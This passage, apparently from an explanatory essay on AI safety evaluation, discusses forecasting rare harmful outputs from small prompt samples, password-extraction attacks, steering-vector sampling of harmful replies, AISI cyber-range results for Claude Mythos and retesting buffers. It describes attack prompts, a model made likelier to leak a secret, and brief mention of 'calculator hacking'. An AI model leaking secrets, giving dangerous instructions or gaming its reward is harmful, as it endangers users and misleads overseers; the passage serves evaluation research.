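Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts another model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

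The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The extreme-value method gave forecasts that were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

The longest of these forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to larger deployments, but they lacked the resources to test this.

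Like Deployment Simulation, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that even then, a small sample may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt. In one of the paper's experiments, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were specially designed attacks. About 87 per cent of random 44-prompt tests would contain no such attack. A line fitted to one of these tests would describe only ordinary prompts and could be far too low for a deployment that included attacks.

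The highest scores may also not follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, the forecast will again be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat messages labeled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had found that their own forecasts were more often too high, so a developer cannot assume that a forecast will overestimate the risk.

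### Changing the model to make it predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the test results to forecast the worst results in the large set, then adjust the model to reduce the error. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords.

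A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In an early version of the experiment, the forecast improved, but the model's highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by allowing only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk. Like the designers of the broadcasting auctions, they make the target more like the stand-in, but only for differences that they can include in training.

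### Measuring a small probability

These forecasts require an estimate of p for each prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick but leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words. Sampling thousands of replies would include those, but would take a great deal of computation.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by sampling from a copy of the model with a steering vector added to make harmful replies more common. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy produces 50 harmful replies in 500 tries, and each was 1,000 times more likely under the copy than under the original. Each then counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful reply, and the estimated rate for the original is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples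 from the original would probably contain no harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues sample from the unsafe copy in place of the original model and use the weights to correct for the difference between the two. They can calculate the weights because they have the original model and can compute the probability it gives any text. The method assumes that the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but the two models don't have to behave alike. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling did.

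They also found that harmless-looking changes in a prompt's wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when users phrase the request differently.

### Testing one version and releasing another

None of this helps if the model changes after the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

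In 2026 AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, and that partners also received the newer version. Someone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the model those partners could use. If attempts are independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once 66 per cent of the time at the earlier rate and 94 per cent at the later one.

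Ten attempts are not many, and if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. But AISI also reports that the newer version completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together the results suggest a real improvement.

The ranges are themselves stand-ins for real networks. They are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network, so a success on them does not show that the model could succeed against an organisation that watches for intruders.

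### When to test again and how much margin to leave

Repeating every long test on the exact version planned for release takes time, and the model may improve again while the tests run. Developers can instead set a rule for when a test must be repeated. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to repeating its tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

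Such a rule needs a buffer, because the model can improve between tests. Suppose a developer considers a 50 per cent success rate on a cyber range too dangerous, and expects a model to gain at most 30 percentage points before the next test, which was the gap between the two Mythos versions. It should then act when a model reaches 20 per cent. The buffer will be too small if the model improves more than expected. Snell and colleagues got only a short warning of new abilities even with fine-tuning, so a fourfold interval could be too long for an ability that appears suddenly. A conservative confidence bound based on the predecessor's record does not help until the new version is in use.

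Forecasts of misbehaviour need a margin as well. Suppose the company will accept at most 50 instances of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. If it allowed for an error factor of 2.5, it could release a model with a forecast of up to 20. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, it would need a forecast below about 2.4. The company would then hold back many acceptable models, but with the narrower margin it would be relying on its simulation to reproduce real conditions.
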